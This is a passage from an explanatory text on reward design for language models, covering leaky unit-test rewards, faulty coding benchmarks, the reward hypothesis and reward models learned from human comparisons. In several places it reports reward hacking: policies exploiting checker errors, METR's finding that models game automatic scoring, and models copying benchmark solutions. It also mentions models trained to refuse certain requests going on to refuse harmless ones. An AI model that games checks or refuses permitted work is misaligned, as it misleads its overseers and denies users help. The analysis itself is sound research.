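Ordinary unit tests have systematic errors too, since a weak suite accepts the same wrong program every time. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested the effect of such errors in an experiment with preregistered main analyses. The experiment trained two sets of policies, with five runs each, for 400 steps on the same 250 Python problems. One set was rewarded using the original tests, about three per problem, and the other using a newer suite with about 105 per problem.

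The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. However, the policies trained on the newer suite were only 0.20 points ahead on problems outside the training set, and the upper confidence bound of 0.75 was below the margin of 1.5 that Zhang had set in advance. Zhang also audited all 2,821 rewarded replies that failed the newer tests and found that 48% were truly wrong, so excessive strictness in the new suite does not explain all of the inflation.

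The share of wrong programs among the rewarded ones was already at its long-run level in the first steps and didn't grow. The untrained model produced the same wrong programs. Zhang could also predict where the errors would appear by drawing 16 solutions per problem from the untrained model and comparing the two suites (a rank correlation of 0.80). The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about what a larger model might find in a longer run.

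### What reconciles these results

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the damage from a checker's errors depends less on how often they occur than on whether the policy can find and reproduce them. A policy can't reproduce random errors, but if the checker wrongly rewards replies that open with "Certainly", the policy can open every reply that way. Unit tests that let some wrong programs pass fall in between, because a wrong program that passes on one problem is usually useless on the next.

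The exact solution in the opening section implies that training should not change the proportion of right and wrong answers among those the checker accepts, since all of them score 1. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, propose that the proportion can change in a real model because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt. In their account, each prompt on which the checker accepts a particular wrong answer makes that answer more likely on all prompts, and each prompt on which the checker rejects it makes it less likely.

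Li and colleagues tested this with a tiny model and 64 multiplication problems, keeping the number of accepted wrong answers per problem constant. Before training, about 13% of the model's accepted answers were wrong. After training, that share fell to 2.5% when each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem. When the same wrong answer was accepted on all 64, the share averaged 16%, but the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%. At every learning rate at which training worked, the share rose as more problems accepted the same wrong answer, but whether it ended above its starting level depended on the learning rate. This would explain why Zhang found so little damage and Egashira and colleagues found so much, although nobody has yet confirmed it in a full-sized language model.

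### Rising reward, falling correctness

A developer who watches only the reward can miss a fall in correctness. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses a checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let p be the share of replies it accepts and q the share of accepted replies that are wrong, so that p(1 − q) of all replies are correct. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.6 while q rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the reward rises by a fifth, but correct replies fall from 40% to 36% of the total.

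Growth in the share of accepted answers that are wrong can reinforce itself, because wrong answers contribute more to the next update as their share rises. Learning to give correct answers may also make accepted errors more likely if the two have features in common.

Moya and colleagues then prove that no one can detect the problem from the training record alone. Suppose the checker gives identical verdicts in two cases, but every accepted answer is correct in one case and some are wrong in the other. Training proceeds identically in both, so no analysis of the prompts, replies and verdicts can tell them apart. The proof assumes that nothing else is known about which answers are right. A person can supply that information by reading and judging some accepted replies, and Moya and colleagues show how a modest number of these audits can steer training away from wrong answers that the checker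 accepts, while raising correctness.

### Faulty checks in practice

Coding benchmarks use the same kind of check to measure models, and recent audits have found many of these benchmarks faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks from a benchmark that OpenAI helped create. The audit found flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, and 35.5% had tests that reject correct solutions. The auditors chose tasks that models often failed, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. But even if every other task were sound, about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks would be flawed.

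OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the tasks came from real software projects and were often too strict, too vague or misleading. Some models had also copied solutions from the projects' histories. Broken tasks can therefore lower a model's score while copied solutions raise it, and a developer who trained a model on similar tasks would build the same errors into its rewards.

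METR, an organisation that estimates the length of tasks that AI models can complete, relies largely on automatic scoring. It reported in 2025 that recent models were gaming such scoring, and in June 2026 it said its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust. Models that learn to cheat in training may also misbehave in other ways.

### Code that passes and nobody can maintain

Suppose two programs calculate late fees for a library and both pass every test. One defines the daily fee once, while the other repeats the number in nine places, among unexplained special cases. Both score 1, which is correct if the reward is only meant to measure whether the program gives the right fees today. But when the library changes its fee, a programmer can update the first program in a minute and will probably miss something in the second.

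More tests can't distinguish two programs that both give the right output for every input, even if one is easier to maintain. A developer can add rules about repeated numbers, function length or comments. These are easy to check, but a policy can satisfy them all with short functions that make no sense and comments that explain nothing. Maintainability depends on whether other people can understand the code and how easily they can make changes that nobody has asked for yet, so the evidence comes long after the score is needed for training.

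## What helpfulness and creativity ask of a reward

Developers who train assistants have used "helpful" to mean several different things, whereas programmers roughly agree on what "maintainable" code means. Each meaning of "helpful" would justify a different reward. Creativity has a more settled definition, but half of it concerns how a response compares with other work, which can't be judged from the response alone.

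### What developers mean by helpful

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) set out to build an assistant that was "helpful, honest, and harmless". Their introduction describes a helpful assistant as one that attempts the task as concisely as it can, asks for details it needs and suggests a better approach when a request is ill-informed. An appendix gives a more demanding definition, under which the assistant always tries to do what is in people's best interests. The appendix leaves open whether that means people's preferences, the preferences they would have under ideal conditions, or their wellbeing.

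*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on InstructGPT, reproduces the instructions given to the people who judged the model's outputs. Under these instructions, a helpful output follows the user's intention and helps them solve their task, which includes answering the question they meant to ask if they asked it badly. In borderline cases, the judges had to consider which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. OpenAI told the people who labelled the training data to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, but told those who did the final evaluation to put it below them for most tasks. The reward model therefore learned a different standard for a good reply from the one the evaluators applied.

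OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, lists maximising helpfulness first among its general principles. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that models shouldn't screen instructions by whether they benefit society, because OpenAI would then be judging morality on a very broad scale. The company also says it intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue. It revises the document regularly, and according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update in August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises.

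Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks the model to consider the user's immediate wishes, deeper goals and long-term wellbeing, without being paternalistic. It accepts reliance on the model if the user would endorse that reliance on reflection.

These texts combine doing what the user asks, doing what the user would endorse later and protecting other people. The three are compatible in most requests, but not all. Suppose the person writing to an estranged brother wants a letter that makes him feel guilty enough to lend them money again. The letter most likely to get the money reminds him of every favour he has received. A year later, the writer may wish they had asked for nothing and had their brother back. A plain request that he can easily refuse would be best for the brother.

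A judge who followed InstructGPT's definition of helpfulness would favour the first letter, then mark it down for the harm to the brother. A judge who cared about the writer's best interests might favour the second, but would have to guess what those interests were. If the rent is due tomorrow, the writer may still be glad a year from now to have had the money.

Askell and colleagues think that conflicts within one person's interests may disappear under a single coherent standard. Conflicts between people are harder, because an assistant can't be fully aligned with two people who want different things. A reward still has to score each of the three letters, and those scores determine how much the brother's interests count, whether or not the developer has thought about it.

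### New and valuable

Requests that leave room for creativity are common. Text generation and brainstorming together made up 56% of the prompts categorized in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

Psychologists usually define creativity by two requirements, which Runco and Jaeger call originality and effectiveness in *The Standard Definition of Creativity* (2012). An output can meet one without the other, such as a random string of letters, which may be original but has no use, or the answer to 17 × 24, which is useful but not original.

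Judging the effectiveness, or value, of creative work raises the same questions as judging helpfulness, but judging its novelty raises a different question because novelty depends on what else exists. The philosopher Margaret Boden separates ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. A student who proves Pythagoras's theorem unaided has been creative in the first sense, even though other people proved it thousands of years ago.

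Suppose a thousand people ask a model for a poem about the sea, and all of them get the same good poem. If each wants it for a private birthday card, the repetition may not matter. If they all enter it in the same competition, the first copy might deserve a prize, but the thousandth adds nothing. A judge who sees only one copy can't tell whether it is the first or the thousandth. A model with no record of its other conversations can't detect the repetition either.

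The reward r(x, y) in the opening section depends only on the prompt and the response, so it gives every copy of a poem the same score. When λ is small, it also favours repeating the highest-scoring poem, which contributes to the narrowing called mode collapse.

### The argument that one number is enough

Both aims may seem too complicated for a single number. The *reward hypothesis*, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed, is that they are not. According to Sutton, everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what has to be true of a goal for this to hold. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

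1. A goal is a preference ordering over histories, which are sequences of what an agent observes and does, and over gambles between histories.
2. The ordering satisfies five axioms.
3. Therefore some reward, together with a discount, ranks policies exactly as the goal does.

The first four axioms come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed. For three letters A, B and C, they are:

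- **Completeness:** A is at least as good as B, or B is at least as good as A, or both.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** if A is better than B, then a coin toss between A and C is better than a coin toss between B and C.
- **Continuity:** if A is the best and C the worst, there is some probability p at which a gamble that gives A with probability p, and C otherwise, is exactly as good as B.

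Together, these axioms guarantee that every history can be assigned a number, its utility, such that the user prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. We can use continuity to find these utilities. We set the utility of the worst letter to 0 and that of the best to 1. If the user is indifferent between letter B and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best letter and a 30% chance of the worst, B has a utility of 0.7.

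If a single response is the whole history, its utility can serve as the reward, and the argument needs nothing more. Over a series of responses, designers usually want a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the latest step. This requires a fifth axiom. Suppose we put the same first step t in front of two histories. The axiom requires the preference between the longer histories to be γ(t) times as strong as the preference between the original ones, where γ(t) is between 0 and 1. A shared first step can therefore weaken a preference or remove it, but can't reverse it. The utility of a history h with t in front of it is then

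u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

Applying this formula repeatedly gives the usual discounted sum of rewards, except that the discount can vary from step to step. Bowling and colleagues prove that an ordering satisfies the five axioms if and only if such a reward and discount exist. So anyone who doubts that one number is enough for helpfulness or creativity has to reject one of the premises.

### Answers that resist ranking

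A user may be unable to compare a frank letter with a gentle one. Completeness rules this out, though it allows the user to think the two are equally good. Bowling and colleagues give justice and mercy as an example of values that may be incomparable, citing the philosopher Ruth Chang.

A small improvement can help distinguish equality from incomparability. If the two letters were equally good, fixing an awkward phrase in the frank one should make it the better letter. If the user still can't choose, the letters probably weren't equal to begin with. A reward model will almost always score one of them higher, and at a low λ even a tiny difference in score can determine which one the policy writes.

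Transitivity looks harder to reject, but sensible instructions can violate it. InstructGPT's evaluators had to prefer the more truthful and harmless output in most cases. They made an exception on low-stakes tasks if another output was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless. Suppose "slightly" means one point, "much" means at least four, and three equally harmless replies have these scores:

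| Reply | Truthfulness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 |
| B | 9 | 5 |
| C | 8 | 9 |

B beats A because it is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful, and C beats B for the same reason. But C is two points less truthful than A, so A beats C. The evaluators had to rank all the outputs for a prompt, so they would have had to break such a cycle. No reward could match all three comparisons.

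Firm limits conflict with independence. Suppose a developer wants the most helpful policy that gives false replies no more than 1% of the time on average. Policy A scores 5 for helpfulness with 1% false replies, while B scores 9 with 1.5%, so the developer chooses A. Policy C scores 2 and never gives a false reply. If half of all users get C, the choice between A and B for the other half changes:

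| Mixture | Average helpfulness | False replies |
|---|---|---|
| Half A, half C | 3.5 | 0.5% |
| Half B, half C | 5.5 | 0.75% |

Both mixtures meet the limit, so the developer now prefers the one with B. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that a goal with such a limit may not satisfy the axioms. Instead, the developer could subtract a fixed penalty for each false reply, but then enough helpfulness could make up for any number of false replies.

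### People who disagree

The theorem assumes a single preference ordering, which a group of people may not have. Suppose three readers rank a frank, a gentle and a funny letter. The first ranks them in that order, the second prefers gentle, then funny, then frank, and the third prefers funny, then frank, then gentle. Two of the three prefer frank to gentle, two prefer gentle to funny, and two prefer funny to frank. The majority preference is therefore circular, even though each reader's ranking is consistent.

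Adding up the readers' utilities avoids the circle, but somebody has to decide how to compare one person's utility with another's. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) similarly argues from welfare economics that any coherent measure of social welfare needs a collective judgement about which values to pursue, and so will inevitably conflict with some people's values.

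A developer can handle differences in taste by putting information about the user in the prompt, so that the reward can favour funny letters for one person and frank letters for another. This doesn't help with the letter about money, because the writer and the brother have different interests in the same text.

Bowling and colleagues extend the theorem to cases where a designer holds the preferences and the agent only receives the reward. The single ordering the theorem needs is then the designer's. OpenAI chose InstructGPT's labellers partly for how well they agreed with its researchers' rankings, with a soft cutoff of 75%, so the resulting preferences were partly the researchers' own. A reward model that pools raters who still disagree may not represent any of them well.

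### Goals that depend on the past

A preference for novelty violates the fifth axiom because a shared first step can reverse which option is better. Poem P may be better than poem Q when neither has appeared, but once P has appeared as the first step, Q may be better.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that no Markov reward can express certain tasks. In one, an agent faces two situations and must choose a different action in each. Suppose two people ask for a poem, and the developer wants them to get different poems but doesn't mind who gets which. If r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the two requests, the possible totals are:

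- P then Q: r₁(P) + r₂(Q)
- Q then P: r₁(Q) + r₂(P)
- P twice: r₁(P) + r₂(P)
- Q twice: r₁(Q) + r₂(Q)

The first two totals add up to the same amount as the last two, so the first two can't each be higher than both of the others. The developer could reward P for the first person and Q for the second, but this would rule out the reverse order, which is just as good.

Tied scores partly solve this. If P and Q score the same, a policy that chooses between them at random will give the two people different poems half the time. With a thousand equally likely poems, they would get the same one only 0.1% of the time. But because the reward doesn't encourage variety, this works only if the poems score exactly the same and the policy can already write all of them.

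The same arithmetic applies to consistency. In another of Abel and colleagues' examples, an agent may move in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one. Similarly, a novelist may write in the first or third person but shouldn't switch between chapters by accident. A reward based only on the latest chapter can't express this requirement without favouring one point of view over the other.

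Abel and colleagues also sampled random tasks in small artificial environments, most with four states and three actions. Each task was a set of acceptable policies. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward, and the proportion that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. These environments are far simpler than a conversation, so we can infer little about language models from the proportions. The pattern may still be relevant to creative work, which often has many acceptable forms with little in common.

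They also show that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them. This problem is less likely to affect a general reward for a language model, because the reward can depend on the prompt, which often makes clear what kind of task it is.

Using several rewards at once can also help. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies (policies that don't choose at random), some combination of Markov rewards can characterise that set. For the two poems, one score could count copies of P and another copies of Q, and the developer could require at least one of each. But firm limits like these conflict with independence, and Bowling and colleagues note that the extra expressiveness always requires giving up at least one axiom.

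Abel and colleagues also consider a preference between two policies that differ only in a situation neither ever reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences from the start, because both policies produce the same history. A developer might still care about the difference, since an assistant that would betray a secret if asked is arguably worse than one that would not, even if nobody ever asks.

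### Putting the past into the state

A defender of the reward hypothesis can reply that the state should include everything relevant from the past. If it includes a list of earlier poems, the thousandth copy of P is a different event from the first and can get a lower reward. Bowling and colleagues show that the first four axioms are then enough. After a history h, the reward for a new step t is the change in utility:

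r(t; h) = u(h, t) − u(h)

The sum of these rewards telescopes, as the shaping bonuses did, to the utility of the complete history minus that of the empty one. A reward can therefore represent any ordering that satisfies the four axioms, including one that ranks more novel histories higher.

This reply answers the objection about history, but it assumes we already know u, which contains all the difficult judgements. Bowling and colleagues point out that the agent and an outside observer may both be unable to compute the resulting reward, since it can require a complete memory of the past. To score the thousandth poem, a grader would need access to the first 999, including those from other people's private conversations. Abel and colleagues also doubt that rewards based on whole histories are practical to learn from. With two possible poems per request, twenty requests produce more than a million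 possible histories.

Proving that a reward exists doesn't tell a developer how to write it down, even for a single letter. A developer could estimate one letter's utility to within 1% in about seven questions by asking a user to choose between the letter and a series of gambles. But a text of 200 tokens, with a vocabulary of 50,000, has about 10⁹⁴⁰ possible forms, so the developer can't ask about each one. Users may also struggle to answer questions about gambles between letters.

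Both papers give efficient algorithms for constructing a reward. Bowling and colleagues' algorithm requires access to the preferences, and Abel and colleagues' requires a description of the task and its environment. A designer can supply this information for an agent that has to keep moving in one direction. But nobody can list every acceptable letter to an estranged brother, so developers have to generalise from a small sample of judgements or work with a goal they know is incomplete.

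### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a reward to a contract between an employer and a worker. A complete contract would state what the worker receives for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts, which economists and lawyers have long studied, are incomplete because people can't foresee every circumstance and courts can't verify everything that people do foresee. Even a simple order for 100 pounds of peas may not mention what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Rewards have gaps for similar reasons, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider these gaps routine and largely unavoidable.

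Their main example is a worker who earns money for each box they carry across a room. If a vase is in the way, the worker walks around it, although the contract doesn't mention vases. The worker knows that breaking it could lead to a bill, a bad reputation or shame. In effect, law and custom add the missing term to the contract. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase.

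A request for a letter has implied terms too. Few people would think to tell the model not to invent a dying aunt. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield don't think designers can fill such gaps by listing a community's norms, because the list would also be incomplete. For example, it may be acceptable for a robot carrying boxes to break a vase in its path if the boxes contain urgent medical supplies. They conclude that AI systems will need to learn to predict what a community would condemn in a particular situation.

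Contract theory also suggests that measuring more isn't always better. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite Holmström and Milgrom (1991), who studied jobs in which some tasks are easier to measure than others. Strong incentives for the measurable tasks can draw effort away from the rest, so it may be better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to reward them for test scores. Similarly, a developer who can measure a letter's spelling but not its sincerity might do better to reward spelling only weakly.

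*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's Model Spec as a living document that changes in response to feedback and to new cases that need specification. In this way it resembles a contract that the parties deliberately leave incomplete because they expect to revise it when they know more.

The analogy is less convincing for enforcement. Workers have interests of their own and can lose money or friends. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that such penalties are hard to apply to AI systems. They suggest building in something like guilt, so that the system registers a loss when it predicts that people would condemn an action.

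Modern language models can often make that prediction, since they have learned from much writing about how people behave. But if training gives higher scores to replies with an invented aunt, those replies become more likely, even if the model could explain why they are wrong. Another model could act as the court and penalise the invention, but its judgement would then be part of the proxy reward. A worker might encounter a particular gap in a contract once or twice, while a policy in training can try thousands of replies and learn from any that the court wrongly approves.

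### Specifying what to avoid

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that developers should focus on what people reject, because prohibitions are easier to specify than preferences. Whether one reply is better than another depends on many interacting qualities. For example, the right amount of detail depends on what the reader knows, which also affects what counts as concise. By contrast, a grader can check for fabricated citations without judging the quality of the rest of the reply. Each new prohibition rules out some replies and never readmits any, and Cheng claims that after enough prohibitions, any remaining reply will be roughly acceptable.

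Cheng offers no new experiments but cites a study in which a model learned mathematics only from penalties for wrong answers and matched models trained with standard methods. However, mathematics suits this approach unusually well because any answer that isn't wrong is right, whereas a letter can be poor without breaking any rules.

The exact solution from the opening section implies that if a reward scores two kinds of letter equally, the optimal policy keeps their relative proportions. Suppose the reference policy writes forbidden letters 10% of the time, dull ones 80% and excellent ones 10%. A reward that only penalises forbidden letters scores dull and excellent ones equally, so even if the penalty eliminates every forbidden letter, about 89% of the optimal policy's letters will be dull and 11% excellent.

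A refusal, like a dull letter, may satisfy every prohibition. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* warns that models trained to refuse certain requests may also refuse harmless ones. A developer could prohibit unnecessary refusals and dull letters, but a grader would then need to recognise dullness, which takes much the same judgement as recognising a good letter.

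Many prohibitions also depend on context. A rule against revealing private information makes sense for most requests, but a letter between brothers may have to mention a family illness. For creative work, a developer could forbid exact copies of earlier poems. This is easy to check if those poems are available, but a model could comply by changing one word.

Cheng concedes that helpfulness, creativity and appropriate tone may be hard to specify this way. Cheng therefore ends by proposing to use prohibitions for safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency, and to learn the rest from people's preferences.

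## Reward models learned from human comparisons

Developers usually find out what people prefer by showing a rater two responses to the same prompt and asking which is better. Scores out of ten would be less consistent, because one rater's 7 is another's 5, and a rater may mark more harshly after reading several good responses. A comparison avoids this because a harsh rater is harsh on both responses. *UniCreative* (2026), a paper on training models to write creatively, adds that comparisons reduce the noise from some prompts being harder than others. But a comparison doesn't show whether either response is good.

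### From choices to scores

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. One or more models write at least two responses to each prompt.
2. Raters choose the better response in each pair.
3. The developer trains a reward model to predict these choices.
4. The developer uses the reward model's score as r(x, y) in best-of-n or reinforcement learning.

The reward model is usually a language model with an added layer that outputs one number for a prompt and response. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, connects these numbers with the choices:

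P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here σ is the logistic function from the section on reward shaping. If y_w is the response that the rater chose and y_l the one they rejected, training minimises the average of

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Suppose 75% of raters prefer letter A to letter B. The loss is lowest when σ of the gap is 0.75, so the gap is ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.1. The average loss is then 0.56. With no gap it would be 0.69, and with a gap of 3 it would be 0.80, because the model would predict that only about 5% of raters choose B, when 25% do.

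In practice, raters often judge a pair of responses only once. Training on that one choice alone would widen the gap between the two responses' rewards without limit, since a wider gap always lowers the loss. The gaps stay moderate because the reward model uses the same parameters for thousands of pairs, and raters made conflicting choices on similar pairs.

Only differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt affect the loss, so adding 5 to all of those scores doesn't change it. A letter that scores 3 is therefore not necessarily better than a poem that scores 2 on a different prompt. Score differences also add up, so if 75% of people prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, the model predicts that 90% prefer A to C, whether or not they do. The best fit gives all three letters the same score for the three readers in the previous section, whose majority preferences formed a circle.

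Researchers first used this method with neural networks to control simulated robots and play video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people compare short video clips of an agent's behaviour. A simulated robot learned from about 900 comparisons to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to write a reward for. OpenAI researchers later extended the method to text, including summaries in 2020. For InstructGPT in 2022, labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine provides 36 comparisons. Evaluators preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

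### What the fit leaves out

Suppose 51% of users slightly prefer letter A, valuing it at 1 and letter B at 0. The other 49% badly need B, valuing it at 10 and A at 0. The average value is 0.51 for A and 4.9 for B. But if every rater picks the letter they value more, A wins 51% of comparisons and scores ln(51/49) ≈ 0.04 higher. With λ at 0.01, this small gap multiplies the odds in favour of A by about 55.

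The result would be better if the raters were less consistent. If each of them followed the Bradley–Terry model, those who value A 1 point more would choose it only 73% of the time, while those who value B 10 points more would almost always choose B. A would then win 37% of comparisons, and B would score higher. Fitting the model can estimate the strength of a preference from how often raters' choices vary, but a rater who slightly prefers A and always chooses it produces the same data as one who strongly prefers A.

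*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies "hidden context", which is anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or which instructions they followed. The paper shows that if a developer samples pairs evenly and collects enough choices, the fitted scores rank responses by their Borda count, which is a response's average chance of beating the alternatives.

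At the best fit, the model's predicted number of wins for each response equals the actual number. A higher score means more predicted wins, so responses that won more often must have higher scores.

The ranking of two responses can therefore depend on a third. Suppose 60% of raters rank three letters frank, gentle, funny, and 40% rank them gentle, funny, frank:

| | Beats frank | Beats gentle | Beats funny | Average |
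|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Gentle | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Funny | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The gentle letter gets the highest fitted score, which implies that 58% of raters would choose it over the frank one, although 60% in fact chose the frank one. If the developer had never sampled the funny letter, the frank one would have ranked first. Ranking the gentle letter first may be a good compromise, since nobody put it last, but the developer didn't choose it and may not know about it.

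Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a distribution of scores for each response. A wide spread can indicate that hidden context is affecting raters' choices, but it doesn't show what that context is or whose preferences should count for more. The scores also reflect preferences that raters share, such as a liking for responses that agree with them or use familiar phrasing. These cause no disagreement between raters, so they don't widen the spread.

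### Ratings and written judgments

A developer can keep some information about strength of preference by asking for ratings. In HelpSteer2, a dataset from NVIDIA, raters marked each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A regression model learns to predict these marks, and the developer decides how to combine them into a reward. Minimising the squared error makes the model predict the average mark, so with honest ratings it would score letter B higher than letter A. But using ratings brings back the problem that raters use scales differently.

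*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) added comparisons to the same data, and raters also recorded how much better the preferred response was. With matched data, neither regression nor the Bradley–Terry model was clearly better. The best model was trained first by regression and then on comparisons, with each comparison's loss multiplied by the strength of the preference. It scored 94.1% on RewardBench, a general test of reward models.

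If slight preferences have a strength of 1 and strong ones a strength of 3, this weighting would put B ahead by about 1.06. Whether that is fair depends on whether different people mean the same thing by "much better", which is the problem of comparing utilities from the previous section.

Scalar reward models, including both kinds above, output numbers without explanation. A generative reward model is a language model trained to write a verdict, such as "A" or "B", often after some reasoning. Developers can train it on example verdicts or by reinforcement learning that rewards it for choosing the response that people chose. The second approach is RLVR applied to judging. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that because there are only two possible verdicts, a judge can often be right for bad reasons, which training then reinforces.

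They therefore also rewarded a judge for covering the points that a good human critique would make. Without this reward, 25.8% of the judge's correct verdicts came with a critique that shared at most half of its core arguments with the human one. With it, the figure was 17.1%. Another language model assessed the critiques, so these percentages are estimates too.

Most training algorithms need a number for each response, and comparing two responses doesn't provide one. One solution is to pick a response from the group at random, compare the others with it, and give +1 to those that win and −1 to those that lose. This requires few comparisons, but the scores are crude. If the random pick is the best of eight letters, the other seven all get −1, so the second-best gets the same score as the worst.

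### How well reward models judge stories

Researchers usually test a reward model by measuring how often it picks the response that people preferred. Guessing scores 50%, but the highest achievable score is often well below 100% because people disagree. In one of the early studies from the opening section, annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time. If every rater sided with the majority equally often on every pair, a model that always picked the majority's choice would match a single rater about 83% of the time.

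*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) is a test of 2,480 pairs of stories that people posted on a Reddit forum for creative writing. The story with more upvotes counts as the better one. To make votes a fairer measure of quality, the researchers kept only pairs in which the winner was posted later and so had less time to collect votes. They also removed pairs until the shorter story won as often as the longer one.

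The best scalar and generative models, trained on 43,827 older pairs from the same forum, both reached 78%, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best off-the-shelf judge. Careful selection of the training data mattered more than quantity. A small model trained on 395,000 pairs without the rule about posting times levelled off at about 65%.

Votes still reflect the taste of a particular audience. Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and found that winning stories often had an unexpected twist or a surprising joke. They also tested the scalar model on new stories by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. For each prompt, they took the stories the model ranked best and worst out of 64 and asked crowdworkers to choose between them. The crowdworkers chose the top-ranked story 57% of the time and the bottom-ranked one 41%. Individual choices are noisier than vote totals, so this result isn't directly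 comparable with the 78%, but the margin is small for the best and worst of 64 stories.

*Beyond Correctness* (2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of texts by language models, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, across eight genres from poetry to product manuals. An initial filter removed about 15% of the responses for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt. Trained annotators then scored the rest for creativity, style and engagement. A pair qualified if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least a point.

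A reward model can do well on many other tests by spotting the faults that this filter removed. On WritingPreferenceBench, four scalar models averaged only 52.7%, and language models used as judges without special training averaged 53.9%. The paper contrasts these averages with 81.8% for generative models, but only one model reached that figure, and only in English. The three generative models averaged about 64.6% over both languages. The two weaker ones averaged 58%, and one scalar model matched the better of these two in English.

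The benchmark's makers describe its pairs as matched for length, but the preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. This may give an advantage to judges that favor longer texts. Two of the scalar models also have identical English results in seven of the eight genres. This may be a copying error, but leaving one of them out would raise the scalar average by less than a point.

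*Beyond Correctness* also emphasises how much each model's accuracy varies by genre, with one model scoring 18.2% on Chinese poetry. But nearly all the accuracies for that genre are multiples of one-eleventh, which suggests that it has only 11 pairs. With 11 pairs, the accuracy of a model that guessed at random would have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points.

### Why the benchmarks disagree

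Training data is probably the main reason scalar models do well on LitBench and badly on WritingPreferenceBench. LitBench's 78% came from models trained on stories and votes from the same forum as its test set, whereas WritingPreferenceBench tested existing reward models, including one built for mathematics. Generative models that weren't trained on the forum's data also do less well on LitBench. *EnGRICH* reports that a 14-billion-parameter model from the family that reached 81.8% on WritingPreferenceBench scored 65.1% on LitBench, while UltraRM, an older scalar model, scored 69.8%.

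Reasoning doesn't consistently explain the difference. On LitBench, generative models that reasoned first scored 72%, lower than those that gave only a verdict. Among the off-the-shelf judges on WritingPreferenceBench, reasoning ability had almost no correlation with accuracy. The two benchmarks also measure different preferences. LitBench uses Reddit votes, while WritingPreferenceBench uses annotators with a scoring guide, who might give a middling mark to a joke that won thousands of votes.

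In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba trained a generative reward model for storytelling. They started with more than 4,000 pairs of stories that professional screenwriters had compared. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged each pair and wrote out its reasoning, and the researchers kept about 1,400 examples in which its verdict matched the screenwriters' whichever story came first. They trained the reward model first on these examples, then by reinforcement learning on the remaining pairs and on others where several strong language models agreed.

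| | LitBench | WritingPreferenceBench | Storytelling test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose preferences | Reddit voters | Trained annotators | Screenwriters |
| Test pairs | 2,480 | 1,800 | 500 |
| Models trained for this test | Yes | No | Yes |
| Scalar models | 78% | 52.7% on average | 54.1% |
| Generative models | 78%, or 72% with reasoning | 64.6% on average | 68.3% |
| Best off-the-shelf judge | 73% | 68.7% (English) | 62.0% |

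Here the scalar model did little better than guessing, even though it had relevant training. It had far fewer human comparisons to learn from than the LitBench models and no examples of a stronger model's reasoning, so the 14-point gap doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the generative format itself.

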